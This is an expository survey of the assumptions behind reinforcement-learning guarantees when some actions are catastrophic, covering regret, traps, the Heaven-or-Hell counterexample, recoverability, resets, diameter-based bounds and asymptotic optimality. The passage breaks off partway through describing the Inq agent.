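# Assumptions behind guarantees for reinforcement learning when some actions are catastrophic

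## Why no guarantee is possible without an assumption

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions, observing what happens and how much reward follows, and adjusting its behaviour. The agent may be a program that plays a game, steers a robot or drives a car. Theorists have proved that many reinforcement learning algorithms eventually do nearly as well as the best possible behaviour, but almost all of these proofs assume that the agent can try actions to learn their effects without causing a catastrophe.

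A learning agent cannot always make up for a mistake later. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives two examples: a self-driving car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards, and a medical robot cannot undo a fatal mistake during surgery. Safe exploration is the study of how to learn under such conditions. Its theory starts from a negative result, which has a short proof, that no algorithm can be guaranteed to do well without some further assumption.

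### Markov decision processes and regret

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. These determine the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′ and the reward r(s, a), which is usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities or the reward. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions directions of travel, and the reward 1 for each parcel delivered.

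A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. An agent that knew P and r could calculate the best policy. A learning agent does not know P, and its choice at each step can depend only on what it has observed so far. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each world it might be in, and updates it to a posterior after each observation.

Two ways of adding up reward are common. One sums the rewards over a fixed horizon of T steps. The other lets the agent run forever and multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The rough planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps in this example, so letting γ approach 1 lengthens the horizon just as increasing T does.

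Regret measures what learning costs. Take a reference policy, usually the best one for the true world, and run it for T steps. Run the agent for T steps from the same starting state, and subtract:

Reg(T) = E[r(s₁\*, a₁\*) + … + r(s_T\*, a_T\*)] − E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)]

The starred terms belong to the reference run, and E denotes expected value. Each run visits its own states. If the agent drives into a ditch and the reference policy does not, the reference policy keeps collecting reward while the agent stays in the ditch, so regret keeps growing.

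Some regret is unavoidable because the agent has to learn. Theorists therefore ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. For example, regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 after a million steps (0.001 per step). Regret of T/10 is not sublinear, because it averages 0.1 per step no matter how long the agent has been learning.

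### Catastrophes and traps

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses "catastrophe" to mean an error that no later behaviour can make up for. The term covers one patient's death in surgery or one wrecked vehicle as well as harm to a whole society.

In an MDP, catastrophes usually take the form of traps. A trap is a state from which the agent can never again earn what it could have earned by staying out. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as a state after which the agent's regret must grow at least linearly. The loss from an ordinary mistake doesn't grow with the length of the run. If a wrong turn delays the delivery robot by 20 steps, the delay is 20 steps whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a million, and it becomes negligible over a long enough run.

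Kosoy also gives a test for single actions. A state's long-run value is the limit, as the discount factor γ approaches 1, of the best discounted reward the agent can still obtain from that state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An action is safe if it preserves this value and enters a trap if it lowers it. A trap need not confine the agent. A robot that damages its motor and works at half speed from then on can still go anywhere, but its long-run value is permanently lower.

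A catastrophe can also be a single enormous loss, without any trap, if rewards in the model have no lower bound. Liaw and Plaut use such a model.

### The Heaven-or-Hell problem

The standard counterexample has two actions, left and right. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0 on every later step. The agent can never leave either state, and the first step gives no reward. Left leads to Heaven in World A, and right leads to Heaven in World B. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it has acted.

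Over T steps the best policy earns T − 1 in either world, and an agent that picks the wrong door earns nothing. The regret is therefore:

| First action | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | T − 1 |
| Right | T − 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent goes left with probability p. Because it has observed nothing that differs between the worlds, p is the same in both. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in World A and p(T − 1) in World B. These add up to T − 1 whatever p is, so every agent has expected regret of at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the two worlds.

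An agent that tosses a coin has exactly that regret in both, so the bound is the best possible. The bound also grows linearly with the number of steps, from 500 for a run of 1,001 steps to 500,000 for a run of 1,000,001. The average loss per step therefore stays close to one half as runs get longer.

Small changes to the example do not help the agent. If Hell gives a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 0, the bound shrinks to a tenth of its size but is still linear in T. With ten doors, only one of which leads to Heaven, the same averaging argument gives a lower bound of 0.9(T − 1) in the worst of the ten worlds. If the agent must pass ten two-door forks in a row, each with its own hidden arrangement, any agent's probability of getting through unharmed, averaged over all 1,024 arrangements, is 1/1,024.

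The example goes back at least to Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Hutter was studying AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He used two worlds, in which the first output decides between heaven and hell, to show that no such universal agent can nearly match every rival in every world. Whatever the agent outputs first, that choice is catastrophic in one of the worlds. His later account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adds that both worlds are deterministic MDPs, so the difficulty doesn't depend on chance or exotic environments.

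Hutter proposed relaxing the standard by counting the fatal choice as one wrong decision instead of as the loss of all future reward. He argued that an agent with too little information does not deserve much blame for that choice. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent, but it does not reduce the harm the choice causes.

Kosoy uses a slightly different pair of worlds and draws a different lesson. In the first world, one action keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step, and the other moves it permanently to a state with a reward of 0. The second world swaps the two actions. The agent starts in the best state and only needs to know how to stay there, so the trap does not depend on gambling for a better one. With discount factor γ and total reward scaled to a maximum of 1, the wrong first action reduces the total by γ. The worst-case regret is therefore at least γ/2, which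 approaches one half as γ approaches 1, whereas in a learnable problem the regret would approach zero. Kosoy concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge about its environment, and that the best way to provide it is often through a human who already has it.

The argument also appears outside reinforcement learning. Weinman's *Online Search*, a set of reading questions for an undergraduate course, quotes the textbook's version: no algorithm can avoid dead ends in every state space, because it must make the same decision in spaces it cannot tell apart. Plaut and colleagues build on the example by treating it as the obstacle that every positive theorem has to get around, and by sorting the theorems according to how they do it.

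### Why a better algorithm does not help

The proof used only the fact that the agent's first action cannot depend on which world it is in. It therefore holds however much computing power the agent has, and applies even to AIXI, which has more than any machine could. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that, whatever first action AIXI chooses, there is an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then receives no reward, while an agent that chose any other first action would receive the maximum.

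A prior does not remove the problem either. Suppose a Bayesian agent puts probability 0.99 on World A and goes left. Its regret averaged over its own prior is 0.01(T − 1), which is small but still linear in T, and in World B it loses everything. The 0.99 is either a confident guess or based on real evidence the agent had before it started, and relying on such prior knowledge is already an assumption.

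Warning signs, such as the visible drop at a cliff, don't remove the need for an assumption. A red lamp over one of the doors could mark Hell in one world and Heaven in another, so it helps only an agent that already knows what it means, or that knows red lamps mean the same thing here as somewhere else.

Cleverer exploration also fails, because exploring means choosing an action for what it will reveal, and here the only action that reveals anything is the irreversible one. Many algorithms with proven regret bounds follow the principle of optimism under uncertainty: they assume an untried action is as good as the evidence allows, so they try it. As Liaw and Plaut point out, this makes sense only if later gains can offset early mistakes.

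In richer worlds, thorough exploration can be harmful. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain, in every computable environment, to approach the best performance still achievable from their current situation. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any neglected course of action might lead to a larger reward. The paper proves that with probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever, which excludes places like Heaven, where an agent could reasonably stop exploring. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) makes the same observation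 about its own algorithm's guarantee, noting that an agent that meets this standard must explore all the traps in case one contains treasure.

The two-door world doesn't let the agent do nothing, but Liaw and Plaut prove a lower bound for a model that does. On each of T rounds, their agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a ready-made policy whose reward can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that committing gives a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes with distance from that situation at a rate of at most L. In the proof, every input is at distance T from the familiar situation. Committing gives a reward of 1 per round in one world and 1 − LT per round in the other, and the agent can't learn which world it is in by abstaining.

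Averaged over the two worlds, the expected regret of an agent that ever commits is at least (LT − 1)/2, because half the time it takes the enormous loss. If it never commits, its expected regret is at least T/2, because half the time it passes up a point on every round. Both bounds grow linearly in T. In this model, permanent caution prevents the catastrophe but also makes the agent useless.

The bound holds even if no adversary picks the worst case for the agent. If a fair coin decides between World A and World B, every agent's regret averages exactly (T − 1)/2. To do better, the agent needs some reason to favour one door, and it cannot get that reason from trial and error.

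### What counts as a guarantee

A meaningful guarantee for this kind of agent bounds regret or the chance of catastrophe during learning. A guarantee about only the final policy is not enough. A method could wreck several hundred cars before producing an excellent driver, and a theorem about that driver would not cover the crashes. As Plaut and colleagues put it, finding a good policy is futile if the agent causes irreparable damage along the way.

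Training an agent in a laboratory or simulator, where its mistakes do no harm, works if the simulator is faithful to the real environment. But having a faithful simulator amounts to knowing P in advance, so relying on one is itself an assumption, and it may not hold. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will meet situations after deployment that no laboratory contained, and Kosoy has in mind tasks for which a simulation cannot reflect every detail of the physical world.

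The two types of bound differ in strictness. Over a long run in an MDP, sublinear regret forces the probability of an early catastrophe towards zero, because falling into a trap early loses an amount of reward proportional to T. It limits late catastrophes less, because a crash 100 steps before the horizon loses at most about 100 points of reward, however bad the crash is in reality.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, bound the chance of catastrophe itself. In their model, the payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the reference policy's product minus the agent's.

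Sublinear regret in the ordinary, additive sense would offer very little protection here. Suppose each step of a T-step run carries a 1/√T risk of catastrophe. The risk per step shrinks as runs get longer, and the risks add up to √T, which is sublinear. But in a run of 10,000 steps, this means a 1% risk on each step, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The paper's goal is therefore subconstant regret, meaning that the total over the run, and not only the average, goes to zero as T grows.

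The total risk shrinks as the planned length of the run increases, because an algorithm given a longer planned run can use more cautious settings from the first step. Within any one run, risk already taken does not go away.

### Three kinds of assumption

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make such guarantees possible into three categories. The first, and by far the most common, is that the agent can recover from every error, for example because every state is reachable from every other (a communicating MDP) or because someone periodically returns the agent to its starting state (a reset). The second is prior knowledge, either of which actions are dangerous or of at least one safe policy. The third is external help, usually from a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked, although the 2024 paper proves that a rarely consulted mentor is not enough in general. Each assumption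 can be tested in the two-door world, where the bound of (T − 1)/2 still applies unless the assumption adds a way back from Hell, rules out one of the mirror images, or gets the answer to the agent before it chooses a door.

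## Assuming that every error can be undone

The simplest way around the two-door argument is to assume that the agent can recover from any error. This assumption, called recoverability, comes in several forms, which differ in strength and in whether the agent must be able to recover its position in the world or only its future reward.

### From ergodic to multichain worlds

The strongest form of this assumption is ergodicity. In an ergodic MDP, every policy, however bad, eventually reaches every state. A delivery robot on sheet ice might be in such an environment, if random sliding eventually carries it through every street no matter how it steers.

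Assuming that an MDP is communicating is weaker than assuming ergodicity. It requires only that, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A town with two-way streets on dry ground meets this condition. A robot that just circles one block will never see the rest of the town, so the town isn't ergodic, but a better policy could take the robot from any place to any other. The agent can therefore undo any error, but only if it follows a policy that does so.

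A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent leaves for good, or never enters, whatever policy it follows. The factory ramp that the robot rolls down on its first day is an example. All the other states must be reachable from one another. The best achievable long-run average reward is still the same from every state, so no action can lower it, and therefore no action enters a trap in Kosoy's sense.

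Multichain MDPs are the general class, with no such restriction. As Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, the state space can split into regions that the agent cannot re-enter after leaving, or cannot leave after entering. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that takes a risky route and damages its components. The two-door world is also multichain, since Heaven and Hell are separate closed regions with average rewards of 1 and 0.

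Papers use "ergodic" in different senses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) applies the word to a regret bound that requires only a communicating MDP, so it is worth checking which definition a theorem relies on.

### The diameter

Undoing an error can be possible and still very expensive. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of the expense, the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest and note how many steps it needs on average. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

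D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under policy π]

Twenty stations on a circular track have a diameter of 10 if the robot can travel both ways, and 19 if it can only go clockwise. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the diameter D also limits how much reward the robot can lose by being in the wrong state. It can reach a better state in at most D steps on average and then do whatever it would have done from there. It misses at most D rewards on average, each worth at most 1, so it loses at most D points from the mistake, however long the run is. In the original two-door world, a mistake loses it T − 1 points.

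### How optimism uses recoverability

Jaksch and colleagues built an algorithm, UCRL2, on the principle of optimism under uncertainty. It repeats four steps:

1. For every state and action, count how often the agent has taken that action there, and record the average reward and how often each next state followed.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of trials. Every MDP that fits inside the margins counts as plausible, and with high probability the true one is among them.
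3. Among the plausible MDPs, find the one that allows the highest average reward, and compute the best policy for it.
4. Follow that policy until the agent has doubled its number of trials of some action in some state, then return to the first step.

For an action the agent has never tried, the margin is so wide that any outcome is plausible. The third step therefore treats the action as if it gave the full reward and led to the best state. If so, the agent earns a high reward. Otherwise, it loses some reward, but the new observation narrows the margin and the action looks less attractive next time.

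The proof uses recoverability to bound these losses. An error in predicting where an action leads matters only through the difference in value between the expected and actual states, which is at most D. The loss per visit is therefore at most about D times the margin, which is √(S/N) for S states, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over N visits to the same state and action, the sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is about 2√N. The total loss is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over the S·A state-action pairs, and is then of order D·√S·√(SAT), or DS√(AT).

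The exact theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

The benchmark here is T times the best long-run average reward, which differs from the best expected T-step total by at most order D.

The argument fails if D is infinite. An optimistic algorithm in the two-door world assumes that each door leads to Heaven, and if it picks the wrong one, it can never use what it has learned.

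Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret. With at least 10 states and 10 actions, and large enough D and T, every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) in some MDP of diameter D. Even the best algorithm's worst-case regret must therefore grow as errors become harder to undo.

These theorems describe how regret grows, but the bounds themselves can be very large. For the two-way ring of twenty stations, with two actions and δ = 0.05, the upper bound falls below T only after more than two billion steps. Until then it gives no information, because regret after T steps cannot exceed T when rewards are between 0 and 1.

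Later work closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds and replaced D with the bias span, the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state can make. The span is never larger than D, and it stays finite in weakly communicating MDPs, where D can be infinite. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gives an algorithm that is feasible to run and reaches a regret of order √(span·SAT) without knowing the span. However, according to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026), its guarantee attains that rate only once T exceeds span¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰, which is about 10⁶⁸ steps for a span of 10, twenty states and two actions.

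Zamir and colleagues greatly reduce this start-up term. They also show that, even when every error can be undone, its size depends on whether the agent knows in advance the span, and therefore how much an error can set it back. The term is of order span·S²A for an agent that knows the span, and span²·S³A for their algorithm that doesn't need to know it. In the same example these come to 8,000 and 1.6 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since they prove that no algorithm without this knowledge can get below span²·SA.

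### Scheduled resets and bounded rewards

Many theorems assume that something returns the agent to a starting state every H steps, and put no condition on which states lead to which. Each stretch of H steps is an episode. The next reset frees the agent from any trap it falls into, so it loses at most H points in a ruined episode.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, give an optimistic algorithm for this setting whose regret over T steps is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

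√(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T.

Once T is at least H³S³A, and SA is at least H, the first term dominates and matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm assigns every untried action a value of H, the most that an episode can yield. H appears where D did in the earlier lower bound because both limit how much reward an error can lose. Azar and colleagues state that their result covers only episodic problems in which the agent knows H.

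If an episode lasts a single step, the agent returns to its starting state after every action. This is the multi-armed bandit problem. In each round the agent pulls one of B arms and receives a reward, and the pull doesn't change later rounds. Good algorithms have regret of order √(BT) over T rounds.

In bandit problems, the assumption that rewards are bounded can replace the assumption that errors can be undone, because it limits the harm from any one error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single pull can lose more than 1 point. Plaut and colleagues make the same point about standard online learning, where catastrophe is impossible because rewards are bounded and the agent faces the same states as the best policy. If rewards have no lower limit, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, a single pull can be catastrophic.

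### Recovering value instead of position

Returning to an earlier state has no clear meaning if the whole history of the world matters, since no history ever repeats. Leike and colleagues therefore define recoverability by value. An environment is recoverable if

sup over π of | E[V\*(h_t) under π\*] − E[V\*(h_t) under π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here h_t is the history up to step t, π\* is the optimal policy, and V\* is the discounted reward that the best behaviour can still obtain from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The supremum over π corresponds to the worst policy. Suppose that policy acts for the first t − 1 steps and the optimal policy then takes over. The definition requires that, as t grows, the value still obtainable approach what it would have been if the optimal policy had acted from the start.

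The condition fails in the two-door world, where the gap stays at 1 forever, and for the robot with the permanently damaged motor. But a robot that breaks an arm and replaces it with a different, equally good one has recovered, although it never returns to its old state.

Whether the gap shrinks depends on the discounting as well as the world. Suppose the worst driver can leave the robot 20 unrewarded steps away from where it should be. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, this detour reduces the remaining value by about 18%. The reduction is the same at step 100 and at step 1,000,000, so the gap never closes, even though the robot can always get back.

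Leike and colleagues avoid this with discount weights that lengthen the planning horizon over time, such as e^(−√t)/√t. The same detour then loses the agent about 10% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and about 1% at step 1,000,000. They show that if the horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating world with finitely many states satisfies the condition, even if the agent only partially observes the state.

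Their theorem assumes that the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than t. Under these assumptions, if the agent's expected performance approaches the best still achievable from its current situation (asymptotic optimality), its regret is sublinear, though the theorem gives no rate.

Without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, because discounting can make a gain now outweigh a permanent loss later.

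### States that may be unreachable

Many practical models are not communicating because their designers include states that never occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the video game Breakout as an example. A brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but it never appears in play that starts from an intact wall. In a standard taxi-driving problem, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

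A single unreachable state makes the diameter infinite. An optimistic algorithm assigns a high value to this unseen state and keeps choosing actions meant to reach it, so its regret grows linearly.

The TUCRL algorithm limits this optimism. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/SA) times by step t without reaching a new state, TUCRL treats that action leading to a new state as impossible. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL occasionally treats such transitions as possible again. Its regret is of order D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T), after an initial phase in which it may be linear. The subscript C restricts each quantity to the states the agent can reach, and Γ_C is the largest number of possible next states there.

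In the taxi problem, averaged over 20 runs, TUCRL learned while UCRL2's regret kept growing linearly. For this test, Fruit and colleagues cut the margins of error to 1% of their theoretical width. Because the theorem's proof needs the full margins, the experiment supports the mechanism more than the theorem.

"Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes" describes TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. The theorem is narrower, because it assumes that the agent starts in a communicating part of the MDP. In a multichain MDP, this means that the agent must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The two-door world violates this assumption, since neither Heaven nor Hell leads back. TUCRL therefore has no protection against places the agent can enter but not leave, although it can handle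 places that are unreachable from the start.

Fruit and colleagues also prove that an agent must either learn more slowly or accept more regret if it doesn't know whether a state is unreachable or only hard to reach. In their example, an action leads to a better state with probability ε. For any positive ε, the diameter is 1/ε and the best average reward is 1, but if ε is zero, the better state is unreachable and the best average is 1/2. No algorithm can both learn in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε for every positive ε and keep its regret to a power of log T when ε is zero. A thousand failed attempts are strong evidence against an ε of 1/100, but they would happen 37% of the time if ε were 1/1,000, so the agent has to keep trying the action even though the better state may be unreachable.

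### The two-door world with a way back

If the agent is put back in front of the doors every H steps, picking the wrong door in the first episode loses it H − 1 points. By the second episode it has learned which door is right and loses nothing more, so its total regret is at most H − 1 however many episodes follow. With episodes of 100 steps, the wrong choice loses 99 of the 99,000 points available in a thousand episodes.

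Resets help just as much with the ten forks in a row. The agent gets each fork wrong at most once, so it spoils at most ten episodes.

This works only if the doors stay the same from one episode to the next and the agent remembers what it learned. The reset must also come early enough. If H equals T, the agent has only one episode, and it again loses T − 1 if it picks the wrong door.

Now remove the resets and give Hell an exit. On each step in Hell, the agent has probability p of returning to the doors, and from Heaven it can walk back whenever it likes. The world is then communicating. The longest journey is from Hell to Heaven, which takes 1/p + 1 steps on average, so D is about 1/p. For a run of 10,000 steps, in which the best policy earns 9,999 points, the wrong first choice has these consequences:

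| Chance of escape per step | Diameter | Expected loss | Chance of still being in Hell at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 11 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,001 | 6,322 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 9,949 | 99% |

All four worlds are communicating, so the UCRL2 theorem applies to all of them. In the last one, however, Hell is effectively a trap, and the theorem gives no protection because a regret bound is uninformative once it exceeds T. Even a bound of the best possible form, √(DSAT), exceeds T once D·S·A does, which happens well before D reaches T. The actual UCRL2 bound is already far above 10,000 in the first row.

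Assuming only that the environment is communicating therefore guarantees very little. For any fixed T, if p is small enough, the two mirror-image worlds behave almost exactly like the originals for the whole run, so every agent again has expected regret of nearly (T − 1)/2 in one of them. Sublinear regret follows only if D stays fixed while T grows.

Recoverability is thus a matter of degree, and depends on how long an error takes to undo relative to the time available. Even a true trap can be nearly harmless. If Hell gives a reward of 0.9999 per step and the run lasts a thousand steps, an agent that enters Hell can never leave, but it loses only about 0.1 points.

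### When the assumption is reasonable

The assumption is most reasonable in settings where someone has built a way to undo errors. Games and simulators can be restarted. Some simulators also let an agent sample any action in any state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent with this access has no need to explore, and *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (Ambainis, Doriguello and Lim, 2025) shows that even occasional access can replace optimism. In a laboratory, a technician can put a fallen robot back on its feet. Errors in software can be even easier to undo, since a database that an agent corrupts can be restored from a backup.

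However, a reset restores only the systems it covers. Reloading yesterday's copy of a database doesn't undo an e-mail or a payment that the agent sent this morning. Engineers can make more errors reversible by extending what the reset covers, for example by holding outgoing payments in a queue for a day. But this slows the agent down, and it works only if someone notices the error before the payments go out. For an agent trained in a simulator or laboratory, resets end at deployment. After that, Plaut and colleagues' point about situations that no laboratory contained applies.

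Yu and Heidt reject this assumption, arguing that irreversibility is pervasive in real systems and that essentially any system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem. A defender of the assumption can answer that many irreversible losses are replaceable. If a company with a thousand delivery robots loses one down a shaft, it can buy another and treat the purchase as the cost of a reset. This is a fair answer for the robot but not for a pedestrian the robot hits, so whether an error is recoverable depends on whose losses the reward function includes.

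Yu and Heidt's own method splits the world into regions within which the agent can always get back to where it was, learns the best behaviour inside each, and then works out which exits are worth taking. They prove that it converges to the best long-run average reward in any finite multichain MDP. However, the agent must know in advance which states can follow which actions. It may also need data from several separate runs or from a simulator, because a single run might not visit every region that matters. In the two-door world, an agent that knew every possible transition but had only one run would know that both doors are irreversible, but not which one to take.

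## Judging the agent only from where it now stands

Theorists can keep catastrophe out of a theorem by assuming that the world is recoverable, or by changing how they judge the agent. Ordinary regret compares the agent with a reference policy that acts separately from the start. The alternative puts the reference policy in the agent's current state at every step and measures how much more it could earn from there. An agent in Hell then counts as optimal, because no policy can earn anything in Hell.

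### How the measures score an agent in Hell

These measures are all built on the agent's shortfall at step t:

shortfall = V\*(s_t) − V^π(s_t)

Here s_t is the agent's own state at step t, V\* is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can achieve from that state, and V^π is the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy from the same state. In worlds that are not MDPs, the whole history up to step t replaces the state.

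Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for an agent that must handle a class of environments. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the class. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average shortfall over the first n steps has to go to zero as n grows. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero. If chance plays a part, these limits must hold with probability 1.

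Another measure, the sample complexity of exploration, is the number of steps on which the shortfall exceeds some tolerance ε. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an algorithm as PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), log(1/δ) and the size of the largest reward. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves an upper bound of order SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), ignoring logarithms, for MDPs in which each action has at most two possible next states, and also proves a lower bound of the same order.

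He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, add up the shortfalls over T steps and call the sum regret. For long runs in MDPs with enough states and actions, their optimistic algorithm keeps regret to order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, use a variant called γ-regret. At each step they subtract the agent's reward from (1 − γ)V\*(s_t), the best obtainable discounted reward expressed as an average per step.

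Now take the two-door world with γ = 0.99 and a run of 10,000 steps. In front of the doors, the best obtainable discounted reward is γ/(1 − γ), or 99. One agent always picks the door to Heaven and another always picks the door to Hell:

| Measure | Agent that enters Heaven | Agent that enters Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | 0 | 9,999 |
| Shortfall in the limit (strong optimality) | 0 | 0 |
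| Average shortfall in the limit (weak optimality) | 0 | 0 |
| Steps with a shortfall above 1 (sample complexity) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of shortfalls (He and colleagues) | 0 | 99 |
| γ-regret (Liu and Su) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Doubling the length of the run adds 10,000 to the ordinary regret of the agent in Hell and changes nothing else in the table. γ-regret is the same for both agents because each spends one unrewarded step at the doors and then earns all the reward available from its state.

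Sample complexity can rank a worse agent above a better one. A robot that drives down a shaft on its first step makes only one mistake, because nothing it does afterwards can change the outcome. A robot that avoids the shaft but takes fifty bad turns while learning the town scores at least fifty times worse.

The theorists who introduced these measures acknowledge this. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent would count as optimal even if it had actively entered an inescapable hell. They say PAC algorithms have the same problem, and they think it is unavoidable when an agent learns in a world with traps. He et al. warn that an agent may get stuck in bad states within a few steps, and that neither their regret bound nor a sample complexity bound then ensures a good policy. They call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

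Liu and Su had a separate reason for their measure. In their example, the agent receives a reward of at most 1 per step in a poor region, up to 3 in a rich region, and −1 in a corridor of N states between them. The usual average-reward benchmark compares the agent's reward with what it could get in the rich region, but an agent with only N steps left would be foolish to head there. A discount factor suited to the time available gives a fairer comparison.

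### What the lower standard makes possible

This standard lets theorists prove learning results for all computable environments, meaning every world whose probabilities a program can calculate. These include worlds with traps, worlds whose rules change, and worlds in which no situation ever recurs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot. A conversation never returns to an earlier state, so an algorithm that needs repeated visits to each state can't learn from it.

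Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in this class. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", and if its policy is deterministic, it makes no such run after some fixed step. A second world could be identical up to that step, but afterwards give a reward of 1 per step once the agent has completed a long run of "down", for as long as it keeps choosing "down". The agent would never discover this reward, and its shortfall would never fall below 1/4.

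AIXI is not asymptotically optimal either, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this in their later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, with a simpler Bayesian agent whose discount factor is 0.9. One action always pays 1/2. The other either pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or pays 0 forever, and the agent initially gives each possibility probability 1/2. Trying the second action at the start is better than never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that it will ever pay is about 1/103, and another attempt would lower the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. If the action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent falls short of the optimal value by 1/2 from then on.

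Thompson sampling avoids this problem because the agent also acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one planning horizon, and then draws again. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. They also show that the agent is not strongly optimal, because it can be halfway through a pointless detour infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues leave that question open.

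Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 paper introduced the first agent proved to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It chooses each action as follows:

1. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan, or "expedition", from which it expects to learn most. It measures learning by how far its beliefs would move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its later and its present posterior.
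2. It takes the next action of that expedition with a probability proportional to the expected learning, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). It does the same for expeditions that it could have begun on earlier steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best according to its present beliefs.

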